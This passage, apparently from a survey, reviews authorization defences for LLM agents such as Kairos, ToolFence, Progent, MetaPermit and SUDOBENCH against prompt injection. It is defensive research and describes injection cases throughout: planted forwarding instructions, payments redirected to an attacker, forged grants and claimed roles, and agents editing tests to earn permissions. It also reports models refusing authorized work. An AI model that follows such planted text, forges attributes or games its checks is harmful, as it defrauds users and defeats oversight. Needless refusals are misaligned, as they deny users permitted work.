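In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that checks the individual values in each action instead of labelling the whole context. They argue that if every action inherited the labels of everything the agent had read, the monitor would have to hold nearly every action for review after the first untrusted read. The monitor runs at the edge of the virtual machine that contains the agent, so it also detects file changes and network requests made by scripts the agent has written.

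Kairos keeps two sets that grow during the session. Tᵢ contains the values the agent has received from trusted sources up to event i, and Sᵢ contains the sensitive values it has received. If event i brings content vᵢ from a trusted source, then

Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ ∪ {vᵢ}

Kairos checks two things before it releases an action. The values that control the action, such as a recipient or a command, must match values in T, and the destination must be allowed to receive any values from S that the action contains. Adding values to T can therefore allow more actions, while adding values to S can rule some out.

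Suppose Nora asks the agent to email the summary to Vera, whose address is in a supplier directory that the policy lists as trusted. At first Kairos cannot release the email, because Vera's address is not in T. When the agent reads the directory, the address enters T and Kairos releases the email. When the agent then reads the secret file, the file's contents enter S. Kairos can still release an ordinary message to Vera, but not one that repeats the secret figures.

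The vendor's document changes neither set, because Kairos treats unlisted sources as untrusted and public. An attacker's address in the document is never added to T, so Kairos will not approve an email to it on the policy alone. The agent keeps its other permissions. But once a trusted read has added the directory's addresses to T, a planted instruction can name the wrong supplier, and the recipient check will accept that supplier's address.

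When the policy neither approves nor forbids an action, Kairos can hold it while the agent continues on a private copy of the files or with a stand-in response. A separate language model or a human then decides whether to release the held action. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, when there was no attack, Kairos completed 85.1% of tasks, compared with 82.7% for an undefended agent. It also reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. A strict version that refused every held action completed 42.7% of tasks when there was no attack and was not measurably more secure.

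The model that reviews held actions receives untrusted text as part of the evidence, so an attacker can try to get it to release an action that the strict version would refuse. If this works, untrusted context has added a permission. In a test where attackers repeatedly rewrote their injections to get past the defence, 8.8% succeeded. These attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the reviewing model treated instructions planted in the document as the user's own.

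## The case for fixing the limit of permission before untrusted content is read

Planted text can influence Kairos's reviewing model because that model decides after the text arrives. Supporters of a permission ceiling want a trusted party to set the agent's limit earlier, when the only instructions are the user's. A stranger's document then cannot raise the limit, because the trusted party had not seen it when setting the limit.

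The position has two forms. Let u be the user's request and Pₜ the set of tool calls the agent may make at step t. In the strict form, the request settles everything:

Pₜ = P(u) for every t

In the looser form, the request fixes a ceiling B(u), and permissions may shrink or grow underneath it:

Pₜ ⊆ B(u) for every t

Under the strict form, nothing the agent reads changes a decision. The policy is therefore monotonic in the facts the agent reads, and it also satisfies the opposite rule, that those facts can only remove permissions. An attacker gains nothing by hiding a label or planting text. But the strict form cannot express Rule B. If the request lets the agent read the secret file and email Vera, the agent keeps both permissions after reading the vendor's document. The looser form can add Rule B or a taint label below the ceiling. A missing label may then leave the agent with too many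 permissions, but never more than the ceiling contains.

### Conseca: a policy written from trusted context

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a prototype of the strict form. For each user request, a language model writes a policy for that one task, using the request, the tool documentation and any context the developer has declared trustworthy. This model never receives the contents of emails or files. Ordinary code then checks every command against the policy.

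In their example, Alice asks an agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send an email only if Alice is the sender, the recipient has a work address and the subject contains "urgent". It forbids deleting email. Each rule comes with a written reason so an expert can check it.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks. The agent completed 14.0 on average without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. They also planted an email that asked for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to a certain employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her email. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where the user's request called for obeying such messages.

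The limit is only as safe as the context the developer trusts. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that even an email address can contain instructions, yet the prototype trusts email addresses and the names of files and folders. If the agent saves an attachment under a name chosen by the sender, the sender's words can reach the policy model when Alice makes her next request.

### ToolFence: fixing where an argument must come from

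In ToolFence, Li and colleagues use an isolated model, the compiler, to turn a request into permitted calls. The compiler sees only the authenticated request and a reviewed list of tools, which is less than Conseca's policy model receives. Agents often get their tool descriptions from third parties, who can plant instructions in them, so ToolFence lets the agent read those descriptions but keeps them from the compiler.

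For each kind of call the request needs, the compiler writes a capability, which names a tool, a number of uses and a rule for each argument. ToolFence takes the tool's effect, such as "financial" or "delete", from the reviewed list, so the compiler cannot pass off a payment as a harmless read. An argument can follow one of three rules:

- Attested: the value must be exactly the one in the user's request or in a trusted record.
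- Derived: the value must come from a named field in the output of a named tool, which must have run in the same session.
- Free: the agent may choose the value, because it does not affect who or what the call acts on.

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. The compiler has not seen the bill, so it cannot specify the recipient, but it can require the recipient to come from the relevant field of the bill. The amount is attested, and the capability allows one use. The bill lists BillPay as the recipient, and a planted message elsewhere tells the agent to pay Mallory.

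| Proposed payment | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $100 to BillPay, before the agent has read the bill | deny | the source tool has not run |
| $100 to Mallory | deny | the bill does not name Mallory |
| $900 to BillPay | deny | the request says $100 |
| $100 to BillPay, after the agent has read the bill | permit | every argument matches |
| $100 to BillPay again | deny | the agent has used the capability |

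A derived argument departs from the strict form because reading the bill turns a refusal into a permit. The request fixes how to find the recipient but not who it is, so the calls allowed by the ceiling include a $100 payment to anyone the bill might name. If an attacker can edit the bill, ToolFence will let the agent pay the attacker. The permission to read must also be limited to that one bill. Otherwise the agent could use the same tool to open a stranger's file, and a name from that file would also pass the check.

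Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. The table shows the results for an agent running Qwen3-max.

| Benchmark | Where the attack is planted | Attacks that succeeded, without and with ToolFence | Tasks completed with no attack, without and with ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | tool results | 21.2%, 0.0% | 66.3%, 64.3% |
| ASB | tool results and stored memory | 40.2%, 4.2% | 71.5%, 67.2% |
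| MCPTox | tool descriptions | 38.1%, 6.1% | 67.2%, 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | several records, read over a long task | 76.3%, 29.4% | 62.4%, 61.1% |

The rules for arguments provide much of the protection. When Li and colleagues removed them in a test on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. A list of permitted tools does not stop an attacker who keeps the expected tool and changes the recipient.

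In a separate test, Li and colleagues checked 285 unauthorized proposals against increasingly detailed capabilities. Capabilities that named only a tool let 89% through. Adding the source of each argument, the stage of the task and the number of uses allowed reduced this to five proposals, or 1.8%. The size of each improvement depends on the test set, to which they had added proposals that came at the wrong stage or tried to reuse a permission. All five remaining proposals came from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. No rule about where a value comes from can catch this, because the value came from the user.

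### Progent: automatic narrowing, approval for expansion

ToolFence's compiler has to anticipate where each value will come from. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) instead lets a language model rewrite the policy as the agent learns more. The model writes the first policy from the user's task and may propose a change after each tool result. A solver then checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not. If it allows none, the change is a narrowing and takes effect at once. Otherwise, it is an expansion and needs approval.

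In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an email titled "TODOs for the week".

| What the agent has just read | Proposed policy | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| the user's request | search for that one email | initial policy |
| the to-do list, which asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack | also read recent emails, look up the user's Slack name and post to Slack | expansion, needs approval |
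| the user's Slack name | post only to that name | narrowing, automatic |
| recent emails, one with a planted instruction to forward the inbox | also send email | expansion, the approver can refuse |

The updating model should propose no change when it recognises the planted instruction, but the solver detects any expansion of the permitted calls even if the model misses it. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee "monotonic confinement", because the set of permitted calls can shrink but not grow without approval. A change that removes one permission and adds another must also count as an expansion, or an attacker could add a permission by giving up a useless one.

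On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

Whether Progent has a ceiling depends on the approver, which the company can set to refuse every expansion, accept every expansion or ask a person. If it refuses everything, the first policy is the ceiling, and the agent in the example has to stop after finding the to-do list. If it accepts everything, there is no ceiling. If a person decides, the ceiling can rise after the agent has read untrusted text. The solver cannot distinguish the useful expansion from the harmful one, because both come from an email that someone else wrote.

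An attacker can also misuse the automatic narrowing. After the first expansion, the agent is allowed to post to anyone on Slack. If planted text caused the updating model to mistake Mallory's Slack name for the user's, the model could narrow the policy, without approval, to allow posts only to Mallory. The attacker would gain no permission that the approved policy lacked, but the agent could no longer post to the correct recipient.

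### A ceiling that no evidence can raise

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, describe a ceiling that stays fixed whatever happens later in the session. When a user authorizes an agent, the grant fixes a set B of permitted effects, such as changing files in one folder or emailing one person. Later, the system around the agent may propose a different set of permissions, Qₜ. A monitor outside the agent keeps only the part that lies within the ceiling:

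Pₜ = Qₜ ∩ B

Suppose B lets Nora's agent read the vendor's document and email Nora. If planted text leads the system to propose emailing the attacker as well, intersecting the proposal with B removes that permission. The monitor does not have to judge whether the proposal was reasonable. Only a new grant from the user can replace B.

Zhang and Zhang prove that no protected effect can fall outside the ceiling. For an action a, let Req(a) be the effects that the monitor has verified the action asks for, and Eff(a) the effects it actually has. The proof is one line:

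Eff(a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ Pₜ ⊆ B

1. The first inclusion is an assumption, that an action never does more than the monitor believes it asks for.
2. The second is the monitor's rule for admitting actions. It lets an action run only if all the effects it asks for are currently permitted.
3. The third follows from the intersection, since Qₜ ∩ B cannot contain anything outside B.

The result covers the whole session only if every protected effect must pass through the monitor, the agent cannot change the monitor, and any permissions the agent delegates stay within a ceiling the user issued.

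The first inclusion is the hardest to secure in practice. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that may run local tests but may not use the network. Someone installs a network tool without the monitor detecting it, and the agent sets the test program to send its output to that tool. The monitor admits the request to run tests, although the real effect includes sending data out. The agent can repeat this any number of times.

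Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem limits individual effects but not flows of information. As with AC4A's grants, a ceiling that permits both reading the secret file and emailing Vera still allows a leak unless the company also enforces Rule B.

A separate check determines whether the grant is still valid. The user's grant lists the kinds of change that leave it valid, and the monitor suspends it after any other change, such as a switch to a different model, even if every permission in use is within B.

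### Why the guarantee is the ceiling

In Zhang and Zhang's model, permissions below the ceiling, B, can shrink at any time but can grow only with evidence. Suppose B lets a coding agent publish its changes, but the agent receives that permission only after its tests pass. Until then, its current grant is narrower than B. But if the agent can edit and run the tests, it can make them pass, and so can an attacker who controls it. The evidence requirement may prevent honest mistakes, but in the worst case an attacker can still obtain every permission in B.

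If an agent can use evidence it produces itself, such as its own report that a document is harmless, to regain a permission that a taint label removed, an attacker can regain that permission too. Whoever sets the permission limit therefore has to accept the risk that the agent will use every permission within it.

Zhang and Zhang show that a system can guarantee an agent's permissions stay below the ceiling if every route to a dangerous permission requires something the agent cannot bring about, such as a person's signature or a test run by an independent evaluator. They also recommend that unused permissions lapse. Otherwise, the agent keeps every permission it earns, and its permissions gradually rise to the ceiling. Lapsing reduces the permissions the agent usually holds but not the most it could hold, because it can earn lapsed permissions again in the same way.

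The argument also applies to schemes that give agents more freedom in stages as they build up a good record. If an agent can produce that record itself, the scheme guarantees only that the agent will stay within the limits of the highest stage it can reach, not those of its current stage.

### Passing a ceiling to other agents

When one agent hands part of a task to another, the limit has to go with it. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, proposes a signed token for this purpose. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, which standardises internet protocols, and not an adopted standard. The first token in a chain lists the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use. Its holder can derive a token for another agent without contacting the issuer, subject to one condition:

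C(child) ⊆ C(parent)

Here C(T) is the set of calls that token T authorizes. The first token thus limits the calls available to every agent further down the chain.

Suppose the parent token permits emails to Nora, Omar or Vera. A child token may permit emails to Nora alone. It may not use the rule "anyone except Omar", since that would permit emails to strangers. If the parent restricts a tool's arguments, the child must list exactly the same arguments. Such a token forbids any argument it does not list, so a child that added an attachment argument would allow emails that the parent forbids.

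Before a tool runs, the enforcement point checks every link in the chain. Each token must carry the signature of the parent's holder and a fingerprint of the parent token, and it must not expire later than the parent. The agent making the call also has to sign it with the key tied to the last token. The enforcement point needs only the original issuer's public key for these checks, so it can make them offline. (Another proposal, the IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), takes a similar approach and aims to converge with this one.)

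Narrowing on delegation differs from monotonicity in attributes because it compares two tokens rather than two requests under one policy. Reading the vendor's document changes neither the parent token nor the child, so with the tokens alone, an agent never loses a permission because of what it has read. If the company adds Rule B at the enforcement point, decisions are no longer monotonic in attributes, but every child token is still at most as broad as its parent.

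A derived token does not replace its parent, so the narrowing binds only an agent that does not hold the parent's key. An agent that derives a narrower token for itself but keeps the parent's key can present the parent token instead, much as a requester can hide an attribute that would restrict its access. In a reply to Niyikiza on the IETF's mailing list, Neil (2026) raised a related risk, asking what prevents an agent at the end of the chain from sending a parent token back to the agent that issued the narrower one.

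Niyikiza's draft leaves out revoking individual tokens and recommends short lifetimes instead. Niyikiza also warns that a misled agent in the middle of a chain can narrow a token in a way that serves an attacker. Progent's automatic narrowing has the same weakness in a different setting.

### When nobody can foresee the permissions

The main objection to fixing the limit early is that the user's request may not reveal what the task needs. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this as a fundamental limitation of Conseca, such as when a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. The policy model cannot read the email, so it has to guess which actions the tasks require. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to log in to a website. The site sends a one-time code to the user's mailbox and tells the agent to enter it on another page, so the agent can finish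 only by following instructions that were not in the user's request.

Zhang and Zhang add that a task's needs can change while the agent stays the same. For example, when a programmer's agent finishes testing and has to publish its changes, it needs access to a remote server that it did not need during testing.

One reply is to set a generous ceiling at the start. This works as far as the user will accept the worst that ceiling permits. In Conseca's test, the request to perform the tasks in urgent emails was broad enough to cover the planted email. Zhang and Zhang concede that a high ceiling weakens their guarantee and a low one interrupts useful work. They offer no general method for choosing the ceiling, and they have not yet measured how their model performs.

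Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest asking the user, or cleaning up tool outputs so that the policy model can safely be given more of them. Asking the user allows the limit to change after the agent has started reading. Cleaning up the outputs leaves the decision to the policy model but may give an attacker a way to reach that model.

ToolFence and Progent allow the limit to be extended during the task. In ToolFence, an isolated model reviews each missing capability against the user's request. Li and colleagues tested the effect of refusing all extensions by switching this reviewer off, which leaves only the permissions compiled at the start. On ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, the agent under attack completed 35.8% of tasks without the reviewer, compared with 44.3% with it and 40.1% with no defence. Switching the reviewer off reduced the attack success rate only from 5.1% to 4.8%.

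The reviewer is a greater risk on AgentLAB, where an attacker spreads instructions over several records so that a harmful step looks like a necessary part of the task. Li and colleagues report that the reviewer can approve overly broad permissions in these cases. With ToolFence in place, between 20.1% and 38.3% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Li and colleagues did not repeat the test without the reviewer, so it is unknown how many of the successful attacks it caused.

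A comparison of ToolFence with CaMeL suggests that a stricter design would not stop all of these attacks. In CaMeL, a model turns the user's request into a program before the system reads any outside content. With Qwen3-max, both systems stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but when there was no attack, CaMeL completed 43.1% of the tasks and ToolFence 64.3%. On AgentLAB, 35.2% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL and 29.4% against ToolFence. Some long attacks need no new permission. They plant false options among the records, and the agent picks one in a call that the user's request already allows.

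## Whether attributes read from prompts, documents and tool outputs can be trusted

An authorization decision depends on the attributes in the request, so wrong attributes lead to wrong decisions even under a well-written policy. The four positions differ first in what they require of these attributes. Supporters of monotonic policies need only keep false attributes out of the request. Anyone who wants new facts to revoke permissions must also ensure that no restricting attribute is missing. Supporters of a permission ceiling try to rely on attributes that a trusted party fixed before the agent read anything untrusted.

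### Four ways for an attribute to be wrong

An attribute is false if the request contains it although it is not true. It is missing if it is true but the request leaves it out. The consequences depend on whether the attribute is granting or restricting. If p is a granting attribute, then for every request q

P(q) ≤ P(q ∪ {p})

under the grant ordering. A false p can therefore produce a permit that the accurate request would not get, and a missing p can cost the requester a permit. For a restricting attribute the inequality points the other way, which swaps the consequences.

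| Error | Granting attribute, such as approval=valid | Restricting attribute, such as source=untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| false | gives undue access | blocks legitimate work |
| missing | blocks legitimate work | gives undue access |

The system must therefore make it hard to forge attributes that grant permissions and hard to hide attributes that restrict them. A digital signature stops a stranger from inventing an approval, but it cannot reveal that a tool never sent a taint label. An attribute that grants in one rule and restricts in another needs both protections.

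An attacker may also want to block work. *Proactive Risk Assessment for Preventing Attribute-Forgery Attacks to ABAC Policies* (Rubio-Medrano, Claramunt and colleagues, 2020) describes attribute forging, in which an attacker invents an attribute, changes the value of a real one, or takes over the source that issues it. The attacker may want to force a permit or a denial. An indeterminate result can also be useful, because a second, more favourable policy may then decide.

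The RiskPol paper gives the example of a policy that admits people to a mobile app if they are at least 21, use Android and are in the United States, or if their role is administrator. Forging an age does not get a person in if the other two conditions fail, but forging role=Admin is enough by itself. The RiskPol tool gives each attribute the same trust score as its source, then combines the scores. Attributes joined by "and" get the highest score, because the attacker has to forge them all. Alternatives joined by "or" get the lowest.

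Rubio-Medrano and colleagues applied RiskPol to access rules from the state of North Carolina, which they had translated into XACML. In one policy that used deny-overrides, forging a single attribute was never enough to gain access, but forging any one of three attributes could block it, because each triggered a denial by itself.

RiskPol is less reliable for attacks that hide attributes. An attacker can switch off a deny rule whose conditions are joined by "and" by removing any one of its attributes, but RiskPol scores the attack as if it required removing the best-protected one. If the label source=untrusted is easy to suppress and data=secret is not, RiskPol would rate Rule B as hard to switch off, even though removing the source label is enough.

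### Why a monotonic policy does not make the agent monotonic

The definition of monotonicity takes the request as given, but in an agent something has to produce the request from the context. Call this procedure f. If c is the context, the decision is

P(f(c))

If P is monotonic, a larger request never gets a worse decision. But a longer context doesn't always produce a larger request, so the agent can still lose permissions as it reads more.

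The version of the email policy that permits sending if role=employee and data=public is monotonic, because both attributes are granting. In this example, a language model reads the whole context and decides whether to include data=public.

| Context, for an employee's agent | Does the model infer data=public? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| a press release | yes | permit |
| the press release, and a stranger's note that calls it a confidential draft | no | refuse |
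| a secret file | no | refuse |
| the secret file, and a stranger's note that calls it already published | yes | permit |

Both examples are consistent with P being monotonic. In the press release example, the added note left the request with fewer attributes, so the agent lost a permission it should have kept. In the secret file example, the added sentence gave the request another attribute, so the agent gained a permission it should not have. A monotonic policy allows a decision to become more permissive when the request gains an attribute, but this attribute was false.

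Inferred attributes also undermine the principle that untrusted context may only remove permissions. If a model decides whether to include Rule B's label data=secret in the request, a stranger's note can cause it to leave the label out, and the agent regains permission to send. Policies compiled from the user's request alone avoid this, because f never receives the note.

A simple condition on f makes the whole agent monotonic. Whenever c′ is a continuation of c, require that

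f(c) ⊆ f(c′)

The monotonicity of P then gives P(f(c)) ≤ P(f(c′)). A procedure meets this condition if it only adds recorded facts. Let the context consist of events e₁, …, eₙ, and let g(e) be the facts that a trusted component recorded when event e happened. Then

f(c) = g(e₁) ∪ … ∪ g(eₙ)

and a new event can add facts but cannot remove any. A language model could even supply g, provided that it labels each event once and nobody revises the label.

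As with certificates, the recorded facts have to include a time so that they stay true, as in "file 12 was public when the agent read it". The condition also doesn't ensure that a fact is true when it is recorded. If a stranger's text gets a false approval into the record, that approval stays there too.

The same construction can be reversed so that permissions only shrink. If events from untrusted sources add only restricting attributes, and nothing deletes them, reading more untrusted text can never restore a permission.

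### Five attributes inferred by a model

The system described in *MetaPermit* uses a language model to infer all five of its attributes from scratch for each tool call. The model receives the user's original request, the tool's description, the proposed arguments and the results of all earlier tool calls, and chooses one value for each attribute.

| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | yes, no |
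| How clear is the request? | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
| How risky is the action? | high, low |
| How does the tool serve the user's goal? | direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned |
| Do the arguments fit the request? | aligned, misaligned |

Ordinary code then goes through a fixed list of rules and applies the first one that matches:

1. Deny if the user does not want an action.
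2. Deny if the request is incomprehensible.
3. Deny if the tool is misaligned.
4. Deny if the arguments are misaligned.
5. Deny if the request is ambiguous and the risk is high.
6. Deny if the tool is only supporting and the risk is high.
7. Permit if the risk is low.
8. Permit if the request is clear and the tool is direct or prerequisite.
9. Deny everything else.

The attributes can take 96 combinations of values, and the rules permit eight of them. Rules 1 to 8 cover every valid combination, so the default denial applies only when the model's output is incomplete or invalid.

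In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. Eve has planted a note in the list of transactions requesting the same sum. If the agent tries to pay Eve, the model should find that the payment tool serves Alice's goal but the recipient does not fit her request. Rule 4 then denies the call and returns the reason, and the agent can go on to pay Bob.

This policy is trivially monotonic because every valid request contains exactly one value for each of the five attributes, so no valid request contains another, as in an access matrix. The agent can still gain or lose a permission after any tool result, because the model sets the attribute values after processing the tool results.

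### MetaPermit's results

*MetaPermit* reports tests on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks in which text from third parties is sometimes useful. Together they provide 1,509 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, each run with five standard attack templates, for a total of 7,545 attack cases. The table compares MetaPermit with CaMeL and with IPIGuard, which restricts the agent to a graph of tool calls planned in advance. In each test, the same model ran both the agent and the defence.

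| Defence | Qwen3-235B: attacks that succeeded | Qwen3-235B: tasks completed under attack | MiniMax-M2.7: attacks that succeeded | MiniMax-M2.7: tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 26.5% | 62.4% | 2.9% | 62.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.5% | 42.2% | 0.3% | 25.8% |
| IPIGuard | 3.1% | 42.0% | 0.9% | 30.3% |
| MetaPermit | 0.0% | 50.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |

The 0.1% for MiniMax-M2.7 consists of six cases in which the attacker's text appeared only in the model's private reasoning, where the model rejected it. No attack caused a harmful tool call with either of these two models. But with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, 1.5% of attacks succeeded overall, and 5.8% succeeded on the banking tasks. The policy was the same in every test, so its protection depends on how well the model fills in the attributes.

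MetaPermit also reduced task completion much more on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo, a difference the averages don't show. With MiniMax-M2.7, completion fell from 72.0% to 69.4% on AgentDojo and from about 47% to 28% on AgentDyn. With Qwen3-235B, completion on AgentDyn fell from about 58% to 14%. CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with either model. When a task requires the agent to follow instructions in a document, a value taken from that document may be what the user wants, but the model has little basis for deciding whether the value fits the request.

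Fixed rules make the decisions somewhat more consistent. In one test, the model processed each of 50 authorization queries 20 times. MetaPermit reached the same verdict in all 20 runs for 42% of the queries, compared with 32% when the same model gave a verdict directly. The five attribute values were identical in all 20 runs for only 6% of the queries, but the verdicts varied less because many combinations of values lead to the same verdict.

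An agent can therefore lose a permission when nothing in its context has changed, and it can regain one by trying again. MetaPermit stores the values inferred for each query and reuses them for identical queries. But it returns each denial to the agent as a tool result, and each query to the model includes all earlier tool results. A second attempt is therefore a new query, and the model infers the values again.

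### Whether retrieved text can reach the user's attributes

*MetaPermit* claims that two of the attributes, whether the user wants an action and how clear the request is, depend only on the user's own words, so retrieved content, including any planted text, cannot affect them.

The paper's description of the implementation contradicts the claim. One model infers all five values in a single answer, with every earlier tool result in its context. Its prompt includes an instruction to treat those results as untrusted evidence, but the model may not follow it, and nothing keeps the retrieved text out of the model's context.

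An experiment in the same paper is consistent with this. The researchers gave the model 95 harmful tool calls, each with planted text that disclosed the attributes and the rules and asked for favourable values. Compared with a run without the planted text, the value for whether the user wants an action changed from blocking to permitting in two calls (2.1%), and the value for clarity did so in one (1.1%). The values vary enough between identical runs that chance could explain all three changes, but the experiment does not show that planted text cannot change the values.

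The claim would be true if a separate model call set the two attributes from the user's request alone. The attributes would then stay fixed for the whole task, like a policy compiled from the request. *MetaPermit* allows for separate classifiers, but the reported tests do not use them.

The planted text lowered the risk value in 16.8% of the 95 harmful calls, but the value for the arguments still blocked all 95, and the value for the tool blocked 94. An attacker would therefore have had to change both the argument and tool values in nearly every case.

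This was also the only test in which the attack was adapted to the defence. The templates behind the 7,545 cases come from AgentDojo and were the same whatever defence the agent had. The adapted test used a single text, which nobody revised after it failed, and ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7, which already resisted most attacks without a defence. Even if the 95 calls were a random sample of such attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 3%. Repeated rewriting did get some attacks past Kairos, which also relies on a model's judgment.

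### What models do with authorization facts in their context

MetaPermit uses a model to infer facts. A simpler arrangement is to state the facts in the context and let the agent's own model apply them. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. It first examined four open-source agent runtimes, the programs that connect a model to its tools and chat channels. None included the user's permissions in the model's context, and none checked a tool call against those permissions or against the source of the text that prompted it.

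The benchmark consists of 135 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a user asks the agent to carry out the action items in a memo, which include forwarding a client's contact list to a colleague. The text is the same in both halves of the pair, but the agent should comply only in the half where the runtime marks the memo's author as a verified colleague, and not in the half where it marks the author as an unverified outsider. Other pairs change the list of permissions that the runtime supplies. A model passes a pair only if it gets both halves right.

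The table gives averages for ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Siu and colleagues tested in April and May 2026.

| Facts the runtime supplies | Pairs passed | Unauthorized requests refused | Authorized requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6% | 40% | 61% |
| source of each tool result | 20% | 54% | 63% |
| list of permissions | 46% | 83% | 61% |
| both | 49% | 86% | 63% |
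| both, and the runtime blocks every unauthorized call | 63% | 100% | 63% |

Supplying the facts more than doubled the share of unauthorized requests that the models refused. It had almost no effect on authorized requests, and the models failed more than a third of these in every condition. Blocking forbidden calls cannot correct those failures, because the runtime can only run calls that the model proposes.

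Siu and colleagues also examined 500 failures on authorized requests. In 22%, the model declined because the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, and did not mention authorization. In 12%, it said an authorization was missing or invalid when the runtime had supplied a valid one. These false claims made up 4% of failures when the models received only source labels and 15% when they also received the permission list.

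An agent can lose a permission because of a true fact, even when no rule requires it. In the pairs that depend on a document's author, the models completed 58.0% of authorized requests with source labels alone, and 53.8% when they also had a permission list that allowed the action.

Siu and colleagues tested forgery by putting a false source label or a false grant of permission inside a document, below the genuine label from the runtime. The models acted on the forgery in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, although 15 runs of each type per model are too few to rule out an occasional failure. DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false grants, and MiniMax M2.7, which MetaPermit used to infer its attributes, accepted 6 of 15. The forgeries were simple, and Siu and colleagues expect more elaborate ones to succeed more often.

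Two other studies had similar results. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 450 controlled tasks to test whether models choose actions according to who supplied the evidence. The models responded to textual cues about a source's authority, but untrusted evidence still influenced their actions. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with text in the context that presented personal details as necessary for a routine task, although the written policy in the same prompt did not allow the agent to share them. The models included protected details in 40 of 90 sessions with such a policy, and in 8 of 30 sessions with the strictest wording.

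### Roles that somebody merely claims

In most policies a role is an attribute that grants permissions, so claiming a role in a prompt is an attempt to forge such an attribute. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how often models accept these claims. Each model received a list of tools, some of which its agent was not authorized to use, and 50 tasks in which the user claimed a senior position and asked for a forbidden operation. The table shows how often each model chose an unauthorized tool.

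| Model | No guidance | Prompt lists the permitted tools and forbids the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56% | 34% |

The figures without guidance are weak evidence that models disobey, because nobody had told them which tools were forbidden. The models also had to choose a tool in every task, so they could not take the safest option of calling none. In a separate test, Uppala let them decline and gave them 100 requests that the permitted tools could not fulfil. With the list in its prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of these cases. The 22% therefore probably overstates how often Haiku would accept a claimed role in normal use. The two smaller models called no tool in only 13% and 35% of cases.

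Uppala's alternative is a proxy between the agent and its tools. The proxy takes the agent's role from a signed token and shows the model only the tools that role permits. It checks the role again when the agent makes a call, in case planted text has given the model the name of a hidden tool. The rate of unauthorized calls is then zero whatever the model does, as long as nobody steals the signing key or tampers with the list of tools.

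In the notation used earlier, f takes the role from the token and uses nothing else in the context. A user who claims to be the chief financial officer therefore doesn't change the request that the proxy evaluates.

### Attributes from runtime records

The same approach can cover approvals and the origin of data. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that takes authority only from the operator's configuration and from approval events issued by the program that hosts the agent. As in Agenra, an approval covers only the exact call that a person approved. It also applies only within one session, expires after a set time and allows a limited number of uses. A report of an approval in a document has no effect, because no language model takes part in the decision.

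*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) proposes similar checks for multi-agent systems. A proof of authorization must be tied to the specific action, come from the right party, cover the requested scope and be recent. The paper also notes that a valid proof is not evidence that the accompanying claim is true. For example, a manager can genuinely approve an invoice that contains errors.

AGATE protects its granting attributes better than its restricting ones. To detect protected data in a call, it compares the call's arguments with short pieces of text recorded from earlier reads. If the agent rewrites the text, the comparison can fail, so the call lacks the restricting attribute and the data goes out. The comparison can also match when the reuse is legitimate. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, AGATE denied at least one operation in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios.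 Taint labels that cover everything derived from a source, as in FIDES, survive rewriting but block more work.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that combines a model's labels with records. The model labels each tool call with the source, destination and sensitivity of its data, and with what the call does. Fixed rules then compare these labels with what the user has already allowed. ConLeash also tracks sensitive data from one call to the next, and uses the tracked label if it is stricter than the model's.

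ConLeash made the right decision at 98.2% of steps in 984 test sequences of tool calls, most of which contained a step that exceeded the user's consent. Some errors were unnecessary questions to the user, asked because the model labelled a later call more strictly than an earlier one of the same kind. The tracked label corrects only one of the model's possible mistakes. If the model labels an external address as internal, the rules may permit a call they should have sent to the user. Li and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to how the rules act on the labels they are given.

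The four-case table suggests a stricter division of work, in which only trusted records supply granting attributes, while a model may add restricting ones. Let G and R be the granting and restricting attributes from the records, and let M be the restricting attributes that the model infers. Then, for any M,

P(G ∪ R ∪ M) ≤ P(G ∪ R)

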